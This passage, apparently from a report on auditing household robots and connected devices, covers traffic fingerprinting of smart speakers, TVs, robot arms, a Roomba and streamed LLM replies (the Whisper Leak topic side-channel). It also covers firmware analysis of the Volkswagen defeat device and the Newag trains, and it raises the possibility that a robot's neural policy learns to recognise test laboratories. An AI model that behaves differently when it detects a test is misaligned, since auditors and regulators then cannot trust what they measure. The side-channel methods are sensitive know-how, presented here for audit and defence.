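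They had three ways of noticing an activation. A camera filmed the speakers' lights, Amazon and Google supplied logs of the recordings on their servers, and the gateway captured the traffic. To find uploads of audio in encrypted traffic, the researchers recorded each speaker for a week without playing it anything and then asked it a short question at least 135 times. They took the highest rate of sending in the quiet week, *B*, and the lowest peak that any question produced, *A*, and set the threshold halfway between them:

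*X* = (*A* + *B*) / 2

Any second in which a speaker sent more than *X* to the relevant servers counted as an activation.

| Speaker | Highest background peak, *B* (KB per second) | Lowest activation peak, *A* (KB per second) | Threshold, *X* (KB per second) | Activations found by both camera and traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Home Mini | 41.7 | 50.5 | 46.1 | 100% |
| Amazon Echo Dot, two generations | 8.9 | 15.5 | 12.2 | 94.6% and 97.6% |
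| Harman Kardon Invoke | 9.7 | 17.4 | 13.6 | 81.0% |
| Apple HomePod | 145.9 | 6.9 | 76.4 | Almost none |

The method failed on the HomePod because the device's background traffic peaked at 21 times the rate of its quietest activation, so no threshold could separate the two. A robot that streams video all day would pose the same problem, since the video traffic would hide a short voice recording.

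The speakers sometimes woke by mistake. In the American tests, the Invoke was the worst, waking at 54 different points in the 134 hours, or about 0.4 an hour. The study's headline rate of 0.95 mistakes an hour is higher because it describes one speaker during one programme. Most mistakes recurred in fewer than a quarter of the repeats, so a single run without mistakes would have proved little. For some speakers, one mistaken activation in ten lasted at least ten seconds. The researchers found no sign of constant or deliberate recording.

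The camera caught four mistaken activations that were missing from the companies' logs, a smaller finding that matters more for audits. In three of them, traffic at the gateway suggested that the speaker had sent audio, but it could not show what happened to the audio afterward. Either the logs were incomplete or the companies had received the audio without storing it.

*Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020), a separate study of 11 speakers, also combined network recordings with light sensors. It distinguished triggers that only the speaker had accepted from those that the cloud service had also accepted. A light on the speaker is therefore good evidence that it woke up, but weaker evidence that the audio reached the cloud service.

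Many smart televisions identify what is on the screen by computing a fingerprint, a short code derived from the picture or sound, and sending it to a server that matches it against known programmes. In *Watching TV with the Second-Party*, Anselmi, Callejo and colleagues (2024) recorded the network traffic of a Samsung and an LG television in Britain and the United States. They recorded for an hour at a time in six situations, including broadcast television, Netflix or YouTube, and a laptop or games console plugged into the set. They repeated each situation with the owner logged in and logged out, and with tracking allowed and refused.

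With tracking allowed, the British LG television exchanged about 4,760 kilobytes with the recognition server during an hour of broadcast television, 4,297 while serving as a screen for another device, and only about 265 when idle or showing a streaming app. The highest figure averages 10.6 kilobits a second, far too little for watchable video. The maker could truthfully say that no video left the house, even though the fingerprints could reveal what the household was watching.

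After the researchers opted out, televisions of both makes, in both countries, stopped all contact with the recognition servers. This is strong evidence that the settings had an effect, because the televisions and the tests were the same before and after. The evidence that recognition stopped altogether is weaker, because the researchers identified the servers by the letters "acr", for automatic content recognition, in their names, and could have missed a server with an unrelated name. They checked their identifications against public lists of trackers and the regular timing of the contacts, but did not decrypt any traffic. They also switched off all the advertising and tracking options together, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of each one.

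An owner of the Enterprise version of Spot could run the same test by recording its traffic before and after switching off the performance metrics.

### From a recording to a legal verdict

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of connected products to show that they designed them securely and deal with vulnerabilities throughout each product's life. *CERTIoT-6G* (Lempesis, Palmese and colleagues, August 2026) connects eight network tests to requirements in this and other European rules. Two of the tests only observe traffic. One measures how much of it is encrypted, and the other searches readable packets for personal information. The other six probe the device, for instance by attempting interception or flooding it with traffic. The result of each test is either compliant or non-compliant.

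The researchers have tried the system on three devices: a camera, a light and an environmental sensor. All three failed the encryption test, the camera sent personal information in readable form, and the light accepted the intercepting proxy. Three devices are too few to say how common such failures are. A device fails the encryption test if it sends any data unencrypted, whatever that data contains. All 81 devices in the 2019 study would have failed too, so the test does little to distinguish careful makers from careless ones.

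Lempesis and colleagues say that some of their tests produce a result in under two minutes, but warn that observing a device too briefly can mislead, because it may not show its full range of behaviour. All of them are affiliated with Mulini, whose cloud service coordinates the tests, so the trial is not an independent evaluation.

Their system could still cover traffic that the gateway method misses. It works inside a 5G network, so it could also inspect what a robot like NEO sends over its own mobile connection. In the trial, which ran on a university's private 5G network, it added less than 10 milliseconds of delay. But on a commercial network, an auditor would need the mobile operator's permission, even if they didn't need the robot maker's.

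## Inferring a robot's actions from encrypted traffic

Byte counts and lists of destinations show how much a robot sends and to whom, but not what it is doing. Ren and colleagues trained programs to recognise the actions of household devices from packet sizes and timing, a method called traffic fingerprinting. The main experiments on robots cover two robot arms and a vacuum cleaner.

### Why encrypted commands leave patterns

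TLS scrambles a message but hardly changes its length. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, a study of chatbot traffic, give the relation as

encrypted size = original size + *C*

where *C* is a small constant. Some ciphers round the length up to a whole number of blocks, typically of 16 bytes each. In both cases, a long command still tends to produce a longer packet than a short one.

Robot commands are repetitive, so these lengths form patterns. A command to move an arm along three axes has to give three coordinates, so it may be longer than a command to move along one. Closing a gripper can produce a run of small packets in both directions, while moving the arm to a new point can produce a single command followed by a larger reply. If a controller waits for one movement to finish before sending the next command, the gap between packets also shows roughly how long the movement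 took.

An observer can use these patterns only if the commands cross a network the observer can record. In both arm experiments, a separate computer controlled the arm, so the commands crossed such a network.

### Recognising the movements of an arm

In *Can You Still See Me?* (2022), Shah, Ahmed and Nagaraja studied the uArm Swift Pro, a three-axis desktop arm. A laptop sent it encrypted commands through an emulated network with adjustable delay and packet loss. The arm made seven movements: along each axis alone (X, Y and Z), along each pair of axes at once, and along all three. In the basic test, each movement covered one millimetre at 12.5 millimetres a second.

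The researchers gave a small neural network 16 measurements of the traffic, including packet lengths, arrival times and how long each packet took to be acknowledged. It identified the right movement about 60% of the time, compared with about 14% for random guessing among the seven movements. The results varied widely between movements. Only 21% of the movements it classified as combined X and Y were classified correctly (its precision), but it identified 97% of the movements along all three axes (its recall). Longer movements were not consistently easier to identify. At distances of 10 and 25 millimetres, the network never identified a combined X and Z movement.

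Whole tasks were easier to identify than individual movements. Shah and colleagues built four warehouse workflows from such movements and tested over 100 samples of each. They correctly identified 97% of the pushing and pulling tasks, 88% of the packing tasks and 84% of the pick-and-place tasks. A workflow contains several movements, so an observer can misread one and still recognise the whole, and there were only four workflows to choose from.

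Most surprisingly, the program identified all seven movements perfectly when the link had a delay of 100 milliseconds, and came close when 10% of packets were lost. A delay that applies equally to every movement should not help to distinguish them. Shah and colleagues suggest that delays and losses made the timing differ more between movements. Alternatively, the program may have partly learned to recognise recording sessions. Packet time was its most important input, and the researchers split their samples randomly between training and testing, so samples from one session could have ended up in both groups. The 60% figure is therefore a safer estimate of this method's accuracy than the 100%, though the same problem could affect it.

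### Finding commands within an action

Tang, Barradas and colleagues (2023), in *On the Feasibility of Fingerprinting Collaborative Robot Network Traffic*, used a larger arm, the Kinova Gen3, which is sold for uses including research and healthcare. A workstation controlled the arm over an encrypted wired connection as it picked up and placed an object, poured water, turned on a switch and pressed a key. The researchers recorded each of these four actions 50 times, and each recording lasted between 5 and 30 seconds. They varied the speed, the object's position, the order of commands and details such as the pouring angle, so no two recordings followed the same path.

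The researchers first tried four programs that others had built to recognise websites from encrypted traffic, then developed their own method. Random guessing among the four actions would be right 25% of the time.

| Method | What it works from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RF | Traffic divided into time windows, analysed by a neural network | 26.5% |
| Tik-Tok | Packet direction and timing, analysed by a neural network | 29.0% |
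| k-FP | 150 traffic statistics | 69.5% |
| CUMUL | Packet counts and running totals of packet sizes | 71.5% |
| Tang and colleagues' own method | Matches with known command patterns, plus traffic statistics | 97% |

The two neural networks did barely better than guessing. This may be due more to the small number of recordings than to anything about robots, because such networks usually need many more examples. The other two website programs did much better, but Tang and colleagues think they still missed the exact moments when particular commands occurred.

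Their own method looks for those moments. It searches each recording for the patterns of three kinds of command, which move the arm to a point, set the gripper's position or set the gripper's speed. To find a command that produces one distinct pattern, such as an arm movement, it uses convolution. If *x* is the observed traffic and *h* is the known pattern, their convolution at time *n* is

(*x* ∗ *h*)[*n*] = Σₘ *x*[*m*] · *h*[*n* − *m*]

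For repetitive commands of varying length, such as those for gripper speed, it uses correlation. Here *x* is the known pattern, *y* is the observed traffic and *m*, the lag, is how far along the recording the pattern has been shifted:

*r*[*m*] = Σₙ *x*[*n*] · *y*[*n* + *m*]

Both formulas slide the pattern along the recording, multiply the values that line up and add the products. Suppose the pattern is 1, 3, 1 and the traffic is 0, 0, 1, 3, 1, 0, where each number is the amount of data sent in a short interval. At a lag of 2, the pattern lies over its match, and the correlation is 1 × 1 + 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 11. At lags of 1 and 3, it is 6. The peak of 11 marks where the traffic most resembles the pattern.

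A peak therefore means that the traffic at that moment resembled the known command's pattern. It doesn't prove that the robot carried out that command, since a different command with a similar pattern would also produce a peak. A burst of large packets can raise the sum too, so the researchers first put the traffic and the patterns on a common scale. Convolution also reverses the pattern. This makes no difference for a symmetrical pattern like 1, 3, 1, but an analyst has to reverse an asymmetrical one beforehand for a convolution peak to mark a match.

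Tang and colleagues counted a convolution result above about 0.9 as a command and, for gripper-speed commands, required the match to last more than a second. They measured how many commands a recording contained, how long they lasted and how far apart they were. A program built from many small decision trees combined these measurements with ordinary traffic statistics to name the action. The most useful measurement was the average length of the gripper-speed commands, but the next two were ordinary statistics, namely the number of incoming packets and a measure of the gaps between outgoing ones. The 97% is the combined method's result, and pattern matching alone might do worse.

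### What the 97% measures

An accuracy of 97% on 200 recordings means about 194 right and 6 wrong. If the recordings were independent, the true accuracy could plausibly lie between about 94% and 99%, allowing only for chance. The researchers followed good practice by testing each recording with a program trained on others. However, they chose the threshold of 0.9 by comparing accuracies on the same 200 recordings and kept no separate set for a final check, which could have raised the reported accuracy slightly.

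The larger limitation is that the test was closed-world, meaning every sample belonged to one of the activities the program was trained on. A program trained on four actions will label any recording as one of those four. If the arm waved at someone, the program might label the movement as pouring water. An auditor often wants to find out whether a robot does something its maker has not described, and a closed-world program has no label for that.

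Shah and colleagues made a partial attempt at the harder problem by grouping some of their seven movements under the label "unknown". When the program had to pick out X movements and treat the other six as unknown, it found 99% of the X movements, but only 54% of the movements it reported as X were correct. The unknown movements still came from the same arm and the same list of seven, so they were much less varied than the movements a household robot makes in a day.

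Tang and colleagues' recordings were also tidier than real traffic. Each contained a single action from start to finish, whereas an observer of a working robot would first have to find where one action ended and the next began. The researchers wrote scripts that controlled the arm through high-level commands. They note that low-level control, which constantly adjusts individual joints, makes traffic more variable. Control by a neural network that reacts to camera images might also make it more variable. The connection was fast and stable, and the researchers leave poor network conditions to future work.

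The method also assumes that the observer has an identical robot and controller to practise on. This is hard for a burglar outside a house to arrange, but an auditor who owns the robot can easily train the program on that machine and record its traffic on the network where it will be used. An over-the-air update could make the training obsolete by changing the format of the commands and therefore the packet sizes.

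### The same robot in a second home

In *Investigating the Privacy Risk of Using Robot Vacuum Cleaners in Smart Environments* (2024), Ulsmåg, Lin and Lee tested how well fingerprints carry over to a new place. They used iRobot's Roomba i7, a vacuum cleaner that communicates with the company's cloud service and a phone app. In a home in Oslo, they triggered six events ten times each. Four were cleaning runs started in different ways: on a schedule, from the app, with the button on the robot, and automatically through another device, for example when a phone left the house. The other two were using the app and removing the dust bin.

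Before triggering the events, the researchers recorded two weeks of traffic while nobody touched the robot or the app. They then removed routine network messages, such as address lookups and connection checks, which left 4,010 of the 5,052,284 packets. That is 0.08% of the total (incorrectly printed as 0.8% in the paper), or fewer than 300 packets a day. Rare events are much easier to see after this much filtering.

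For each event, the researchers listed the first 20 packet sizes in the filtered traffic and noted whether the robot had sent or received each packet. They looked for a signature, a set of sizes that occurred in all ten runs, in any order. Each set had two to nine sizes. For two events they also found looser versions with fewer sizes, for a total of nine signatures.

They then reset the robot, moved it to a home in Drammen and triggered every event ten more times. The table gives the result of the best signature for each event.

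| Event | Runs recognised in the second home | False alarms among the 50 other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled cleaning | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| Using the app | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| Removing the bin | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Automated cleaning | 6 of 10 | 10 |
| Cleaning started from the app | 0 of 10 | 0 |
| Cleaning started with the button | 0 of 10 | 0 |

Every signature had matched all ten of its runs in Oslo, but five of the nine matched none in Drammen. The stricter signature for using the app was one of those five, so the 10 out of 10 in the table comes only from the looser one. An observer would not have known in advance which of the two to trust.

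The recorded packet sizes show why some signatures failed. Whenever someone started a cleaning run from the app in Oslo, the robot received a 1,239-byte packet. In Drammen, the corresponding packets ranged from 869 to 1,200 bytes. The packets may have contained details specific to the home or the cleaning job, such as room names or settings. A signature can therefore look reliable after ten identical repetitions in one place but be specific to that place.

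The successes also come from a small number of runs. At 95% confidence, ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a true recognition rate as low as 74%, and no false alarms in 50 runs with a false-alarm rate of nearly 6%. As in the Kinova study, each test file contained one event the researchers had triggered themselves. They did not report how often the signatures would appear by chance in weeks of ordinary traffic.

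In Oslo, the robot looked up the same two server names in all 40 cleaning runs and in none of the 20 other events. An observer could therefore tell that the robot was cleaning, even without knowing which of the four kinds of cleaning it was doing.

### When the action is rare

Laboratory tests usually contain equal numbers of each action, but a household robot spends most of its time not doing the action an auditor is looking for. Suppose the auditor divides a recording into short windows, 1 in 1,000 of which contains the action, and the program misses 3% of the windows with the action and raises a false alarm in 3% of those without it.

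Out of 100,000 windows, 100 contain the action and the program flags 97 of them. It also flags 3% of the other 99,900, which is 2,997 false alarms. The share of alarms that are right is

97 / (97 + 2,997) ≈ 3.1%

Although the program classifies 97% of the windows correctly, about 97 in 100 of its alarms would be wrong. With 30-second windows, a day would include about three real cases and 86 false alarms. For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 3% to about 0.1%.

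If the program had two independent chances to detect the same event and raised an alarm both times, the probability that the alarm was right would rise to about 51%. With three alarms from three independent chances, it would reach 97%. Successive windows are seldom independent, however, because whatever caused an error in one may still be there in the next.

An auditor can also use alarms to choose which video to review. Checking 89 half-minute clips takes about 45 minutes, far less than watching a whole day of footage. But the camera already records visible actions such as pouring water. Traffic fingerprinting is most useful for events that a camera does not capture, such as a remote session or an upload of recorded speech, and ground truth is hardest to obtain for these events.

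### When the commands never leave the robot

The two arms were easy to study because another computer sent their movement commands over a cable. When a robot's policy runs on board, those commands stay inside the robot, so even a better program or more training data can't recover them from a recording made at the router.

A robot that runs its policy on board may still send messages about its activity. The Roomba steers itself, so its traffic is closer to such a robot's than the arms' traffic is. Ulsmåg and colleagues recognised events that led the Roomba, the app and the cloud service to exchange data, such as the start of a scheduled run. They did not recover the robot's path or tell when it turned left. A humanoid with an on-board policy might report that a task had begun or that its battery was low. An observer might be able to fingerprint those reports, but they would contain only what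 the maker had chosen to send. If the robot stored its reports and sent them at night, their timing would no longer show when the events had happened.

If a robot relies on a cloud planner, an observer might infer the kind of task from the requests and plans sent over the network, but probably not the individual movements.

### A person or a program?

No published study appears to have tested whether an observer can tell an autonomous robot from a teleoperated one by its encrypted traffic. The arm experiments come close to testing this. Shah and colleagues describe their arm as teleoperated because a separate controller sent it commands, but they had programmed the movements, and no person steered the arm during the recordings. Tang and colleagues explain how scripted control differs from teleoperation and expect both to leave patterns in the traffic, but they recorded only scripted control.

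The Roomba experiment tested whether traffic reveals how a job began. In the second home, the signatures identified every scheduled run but none of the runs that a person had started with the app or the button. The researchers could recognise other human activity, such as using the app, but that does not show who is steering the robot.

A direct test would have the same robot perform the same tasks under its own policy, a cloud planner and several human operators. The researchers would then need to try their program on operators, homes and software versions that weren't in its training data. A person might leave recognisable pauses and reaction times in the commands, but an operator's station may hide those pauses by sending hand positions at a fixed rate even when the hands are still. If human help is rare, most of the alarms from even a good program will be false. For now, an auditor who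 sees video leaving the robot and small messages returning can't cite a measured error rate for the conclusion that a person was in control.

### Conversations with a model in the cloud

Researchers have studied remote AI models more thoroughly than remote robots. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and many services send each token as soon as it is ready. Encryption preserves the length of the text, so packet sizes can then reveal the sequence of word lengths in a reply. The gaps between packets show how quickly the model produced the reply.

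In 2024, Weiss and colleagues used token lengths to reconstruct 27% of AI assistants' responses and infer the topic of 53%, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026). *SkillWatermark* (2026) reports that this attack no longer works because several providers now add padding or send tokens in groups. A later method, NetEcho, can still reconstruct text in some specialised fields, including medicine and law.

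McDonald and Bar Or, who work at Microsoft, tried to recognise only the topic of a conversation. They asked 28 models about one topic, the legality of money laundering, in 100 different phrasings, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They tested their programs on phrasings not used in training. Their score averages precision over different levels of recall, so a perfect program gets 100% and guessing gets about 50%. In the paper's table, the programs scored above 97% on 17 of the 28 models, although the text gives that threshold as 98%. The topic was harder to recognise with Google's models, at 82% to 84%, and hardest with Amazon's, at 71% to 78%.

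They also projected their results to a setting with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one on the topic. For 17 models, they projected that every alarm would be right if the observer accepted missing at least 80% of the target conversations. When the program had to find half of them, precision stayed perfect for only eight of those models and fell to 10.5% or less for the other nine. An observer can reduce false alarms by reporting only the clearest cases, but will miss most of the others. An auditor who needs a single counterexample might accept those misses, but they would prevent an auditor from showing that something never happened.

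Even the perfect figures are uncertain. If the program had raised no false alarms on the 11,716 unrelated questions, its true false-alarm rate could still be about 1 in 3,900, by the rule of three. With 10,000 unrelated conversations for every target conversation, and the program finding a fifth of the targets, as few as 7% of its alarms might be right. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading these projections cautiously.

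The researchers notified the providers in June 2025 and collected all their data before any fixes. OpenAI and xAI added protections in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to make changes or did not reply. OpenAI and Microsoft now add text of random length to each part of a streamed response. In a test on one Microsoft-hosted model, this lowered the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. In its announcement, *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft says it considers the remaining risk no longer practical. The score is still high, but nearly half the test conversations were on the target topic, and a small loss of accuracy matters much more when the topic is rare.

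AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps and call on other software, also leave clues in their encrypted traffic. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found that activities such as searching the web and generating an image produce different patterns of bursts and pauses. The researchers' program distinguished five kinds of behaviour with 94.1% accuracy, and identified which of 50 agents a person was using with an F1 score of 0.866 in a closed-world test. When the traffic included agents that the program had not been trained on, the typical score stayed above 0.80. This test was harder than any that either arm experiment passed, though it involved chat agents and not robots.

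The largest of these studies also shows how much such results depend on the set-up. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten models running on their own server. Their program classified users' requests into six kinds, such as a summary or a piece of code. The abstract gives an accuracy of 76.7%, but the detailed results are 65% to 67%, against 17% for guessing. For teams of AI agents working on ten kinds of task, the program identified the task with up to 90.7% accuracy. However, accuracy fell from 83% to 52% when the researchers trained the program on teams coordinated in one way and tested it on teams coordinated in another. The Roomba signatures had failed in a similar way when the robot was moved to a different home.

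None of these experiments involved a robot's planner. The planner that directed Spot in Google DeepMind's demonstration returns text, so its replies could leave similar patterns if the service streams them. But the robot also uploads video, and its planner may send short instructions instead of long answers, which would give an observer less to analyze. According to *Detecting Shadow AI*, this kind of analysis requires a recording point on the network and a separately trained program for each agent and provider, and it gives only a probable answer.

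Pouryousef and colleagues' program could still help an auditor detect whether a company had replaced a robot's planner on its server, since the change might shift the traffic pattern. The program was 97.7% accurate at identifying which of the ten models had produced a reply, and it could distinguish two models that shared the same base but had different further training. The auditor would need to give the robot the same requests before and after the suspected change, because rewording the requests reduced the program's accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5% even though the models were the same.

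## What firmware analysis can establish

Traffic recordings let an auditor infer what a robot did. The robot's firmware contains the instructions it follows, including those for situations that never arose during a recording. An auditor who can read these instructions may find a hidden trigger without knowing in advance how to set it off.

### Taking an image apart

An analyst starts by getting a firmware image from an update file or from the device's storage. A maker can block both routes by encrypting the files or by choosing a processor that prevents access to its stored code. An analyst who has only an encrypted image can learn little beyond its size.

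A readable firmware image usually unpacks into folders and files. Surve and colleagues note that humanoids depend on Linux and often on ROS, a widely used collection of robot software that passes messages between programs. Existing tools for these systems let analysts list the programs, see which ones start automatically and recognise standard components. Analysts may also find server names and settings that switch features on or off in configuration files, unless the maker has encrypted those files separately.

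Reconstructing what a program does takes much longer. Programmers write source code with meaningful names and comments, but the compiler that turns it into machine instructions usually discards them. In static analysis, the analyst works out the program's logic from those instructions without running them. Analysts often follow a piece of data through the code, for example from the microphone to the function that sends packets. Static analysis can cover branches that ordinary use would never reach. Makers can slow it down with obfuscation, which deliberately makes a program's structure hard to follow. No general method can determine for every possible program whether it will ever do a particular thing, but analysts can prove it either way for many individual programs, especially small ones.

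In dynamic analysis, the analyst runs the software and records the files it opens, the messages it sends and the values it holds in memory. This can reveal data that is stored only in encrypted form. The analyst needs either the device itself or an emulator, a program that imitates the device's hardware. Robot software that expects signals from dozens of motors may not start without them, and some software checks for an emulator and behaves differently if it detects one. Dynamic analysis also covers only the branches that run during the test, so, like a traffic recording, it can miss a rare trigger.

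The protections that keep thieves and saboteurs out of a robot also keep out auditors. Surve and colleagues gave three humanoids, Pepper, the G1 EDU and Digit, security scores between 39.9% and 79.5%. The scores cover many defences besides firmware protection, but a robot that scores well will generally be harder to audit from the outside.

### Volkswagen's test detector

For years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests. Regulators ran these tests on a chassis dynamometer, rollers that let the wheels turn while the car stands still. The driver followed a published speed profile. The main American profile, FTP-75, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 kilometres.

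In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University fitted diesel cars with portable instruments and drove them on American roads. Two Volkswagens emitted many times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, though both had met the standard on a dynamometer. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of evading its tests. The road measurements proved that the cars polluted too much but could not show which software instructions were responsible or which other models contained them.

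Contag, Li and colleagues (2017), in *How They Did It*, answered those questions by analysing the firmware of the engine control unit, the computer that runs the engine. They found that the decision depended on a function innocuously named "acoustic condition". When the engine starts, the function checks that temperatures and air pressure are within limits so wide that almost any start qualifies. It then treats the car as under test until something rules that out.

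The main check compares the distance driven, *d*, with the time since the car set off, *t*. For each known test, the firmware stores two curves that form a band around the correct distance:

*d*_lower(*t*) ≤ *d* ≤ *d*_upper(*t*)

If the car leaves the band, the software removes that test from its list. Once the list is empty, it switches to the settings for normal driving. A driver who spends ten minutes on a motorway at 120 kilometres an hour covers 20 kilometres, more than the whole of FTP-75, and so leaves that band early. A car on the rollers stays inside the band because its driver follows the test profile.

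The switch changed how the engine injected fuel and how much exhaust gas it recirculated. Recirculation reduces nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which wears out the particle filter. According to the New York Attorney General's complaint, the filter would last only 50,000 miles in normal use, while Volkswagen had to meet a standard of 120,000.

Contag and colleagues then wrote a program, CurveDiff, to search for the same design in other images. It looks for code that reads two curves at the same moment in time and checks whether a third value lies between the results. It then extracts the curves and compares them with published test cycles. They ran it on 963 images. It timed out on 20 and could not process another 19, which left 924 (the paper's introduction gives 926). It found a potential defeat device in 406 of these, or 44%, and 333 of those had at least one test profile switched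 on. In 247 images, it also confirmed that the result of the check changed the exhaust recirculation settings. It took less than two minutes per image on average, at least a hundred times faster than a dynamometer test.

### Why the rules were readable

The engine firmware was unusually open to inspection. Volkswagen offered official images to repair shops through a web portal. Car enthusiasts who modify their engines also traded documents bearing the copyright of Bosch, which built the control unit and wrote its code. These included diagrams of each function and files that matched names to memory addresses. The researchers couldn't be sure the documents were genuine, so they checked key parts against the code.

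The rule was also easy to recognise once they had found it. It compared time and distance with stored curves that enclosed the published official test cycles. The finding therefore did not depend on the leaked names. A maker could dispute what "acoustic condition" meant, but it would struggle to explain why the code contained curves that enclosed a government test cycle.

Contag and colleagues chose static analysis partly because the firmware was hard to run in an emulator. Felix Domke, one of the researchers, had already confirmed the function on his own Volkswagen Sharan by driving it through the test cycle and logging the data. He and Daniel Lange had presented early technical findings about the car in a 2015 talk, *The exhaust emissions scandal Dieselgate*.

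CurveDiff searches for only one design, so the 518 images in which it found nothing could contain another. The Fiat 500X used a simpler design, which the researchers found by hand. The car's exhaust system has a catalyst that traps nitrogen oxides and needs regular cleaning. One set of rules, which Bosch's documents label with the term for official approval, can start a cleaning only in the first 1,600 seconds after the engine starts. After that, only the "real driving" rules can start one, and cleaning becomes less frequent. The European test of the time lasted just under 1,200 seconds. CurveDiff cannot find this design because it uses a timer instead of curves. A week before the first public accusation, Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesels could detect a laboratory test, which a timer does not strictly do.

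### The trains that would not start

Volkswagen admitted what it had done. In a Polish case, the maker disputes both the analysts' findings and their right to look.

In 2017, the manufacturer Newag delivered 11 Impuls trains to Koleje Dolnośląskie, a regional operator in southwest Poland. Four years later, the trains were due for a major overhaul. Newag bid for the work, but the operator chose an independent workshop, SPS. The contract allowed 60 working days per train. Seven months after signing it, SPS still could not get the trains to start, according to the chronology in Newag's *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* ("Is Polish rail safe?", 2025).

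SPS turned to Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers. 404 Media's *Polish Hackers Repaired Trains the Manufacturer Artificially Bricked* reports that three of the group's members got a train running again. In *We've not been trained for this*, Kowalczyk, q3k and Stepniewicz say they found code that simulated failures when it detected an attempt at servicing. Techdirt's *Train Maker Sues Hackers For Exposing Dodgy Efforts To Make Train Repairs* describes two of the reported conditions: a satellite position at an independent repair company, and a replacement part without a serial number that the manufacturer had approved. The trade publication RAILTARGET mentions another function that was supposed to stop a train after a million kilometres.

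Newag denies that it ever built in anything to cause breakdowns or keep competitors from servicing its trains. It argues that it had no motive, because maintenance makes up only about 5% of its business and breakdowns damage its reputation. It blames the failed overhaul on SPS, which it says lacked the necessary software licence and skills, and warns that the intrusion itself could have caused faults.

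The argument about motive is weak here because Newag had bid for this job and lost. The intrusion also can't explain the original problem, since by Newag's own chronology the trains were failing to start before SPS brought in the hackers. Woźniak reports in *Newag admits* that the company has since accepted that the group did not modify the trains' software. But code read from a train does not show who wrote it or why. If Newag had digitally signed the software, a valid signature would at least show that the company had approved the code.

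Krechetov and Savenkova (2024), in *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*, report that Newag sued SPS and Dragon Sector in Warsaw for defamation and copyright infringement, seeking €1.37 million, and that SPS was preparing a counterclaim. The copyright case opened on 28 August 2024. iFixit's *Polish Train Maker Is Suing the Hackers Who Exposed Its Anti-Repair Tricks*, in circulation by August 2025, reports that Newag had filed two suits and that three more trains had locked up. Newag at first refused to unlock them, then relented. As of late 2026, no judgment in either suit appears to have been reported.

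Newag says that the Polish competition office declined to open a case in 2022 because it considered the matter a contractual dispute. By December 2023, the office was investigating the company, according to Gizmodo's *How a Group of Train Hackers Exposed a Right-to-Repair Nightmare*. In March 2024, Poland's anti-corruption bureau, the CBA, began auditing a 2016 contract for 17 Newag trains in another region. The audit covers technical solutions that Newag may have applied, according to the bureau's notice, *Inspection of the contract for the supply of electric multiple units*.

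In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-13/20 that the lawful purchaser of a program may decompile it (reconstruct readable code from the machine instructions) to correct errors, including by disabling a function. Newag argues that neither the operator nor SPS was a lawful holder of the control software, because neither had bought a licence for it. If a court agrees, a robot's owner may have no right to examine its code.

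### A policy stored as numbers

Robots contain plenty of written code, which analysts can study as Contag and colleagues studied the engine software. Static analysis may find, for example, a rule that switches the microphone on at night. But when a neural network controls the robot's movements, the part of the firmware that matters most to their safety is the network's weights, which are stored as a file of numbers.

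The size of a neural network file gives a rough count of the network's parameters. Figure's System 0 has 10 million, so at two bytes each it would take up about 20 megabytes. Many file formats also record the arrangement of the layers and the number of inputs and outputs. A network with 43 outputs on a robot with 43 movable axes is probably a movement policy. The surrounding code shows which camera images and joint measurements go into the network, and whether its outputs go straight to the motors or first pass through a coded limit on speed or force. If every route to the motors passes through that limit, the analyst has strong evidence about what the network can't do, whatever its parameter values.

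The numbers themselves are much harder to interpret. A neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, that multiply their inputs by weights, add the results and pass on the total. Suppose one neuron receives a vehicle's speed *v*, in metres per second, and its steering angle *s*, in degrees, and computes

*a* = max(0, 2*v* − 0.5*s* − 3)

At 5 metres per second with the wheel straight, *a* is 7. With the wheel turned by 20 degrees, the sum is −3, so *a* is 0. This neuron is active when the vehicle drives straight and inactive when it turns sharply, so a network could use it to help tell a roller test from road driving.

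A neuron with two labelled inputs is easy to read. In a real policy, most neurons receive the outputs of hundreds of others, and no label gives their meaning. A network could have learned to recognise a test laboratory even if no line of code refers to one. The recognition might depend on thousands of weights that also help the robot to detect cups. The firmware would then contain no stored curve to compare with a published test, and no constant such as 20 degrees. This could happen without anyone intending it, because a robot that practised mostly in one laboratory might work better there.

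An analyst who reads only the code can establish that a policy is present and how it connects to the rest of the robot, but not how the robot will behave. If the file containing the policy's weights is readable, the analyst can copy it, run the policy on another computer and inspect the weights without the maker's help, although the inspection methods have their own blind spots. The analyst also needs the code that prepares the camera images and joint measurements, because the policy will produce meaningless movements if its inputs are in the wrong order or scale.

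### The version that was examined and the version that runs

A firmware analysis applies only to the image examined. Volkswagen's software shows how much can change between versions. The table compares the acoustic condition in four of the Bosch documents that Contag and colleagues collected. These documents cover different models in one family of engine computers.

| Date of document | Test profiles checked | Engine software modules that use the result |
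|---|---|---|
| October 2005 | 0 | 1 |
| May 2007 | 5 | 1 |
| February 2008 | 5 | 3 |
| March 2009 | 7 | 10 |

An analyst who examined only the 2005 version would have found no test profiles. Later versions checked for ten. Four firmware images, apparently released for the Passat in December 2014, also ruled out three of those profiles if the steering wheel was turned more than 20 degrees for over a second, which does not happen when a car is tested on rollers. California's regulator was already investigating Volkswagen's emissions by then.

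A maker can also change a device's behaviour without changing its code. Bosch wrote the engine software, and the car makers adjusted it by setting constants. In 73 of the 406 images that CurveDiff flagged, the checking code was present but every profile was switched off. Six images for the Amarok pickup from April 2013 had no active profiles, but four from the following month did. If a robot downloads its settings each time it starts, an analyst who has only the firmware image might find a dormant feature but could not tell whether the maker had since switched it on.

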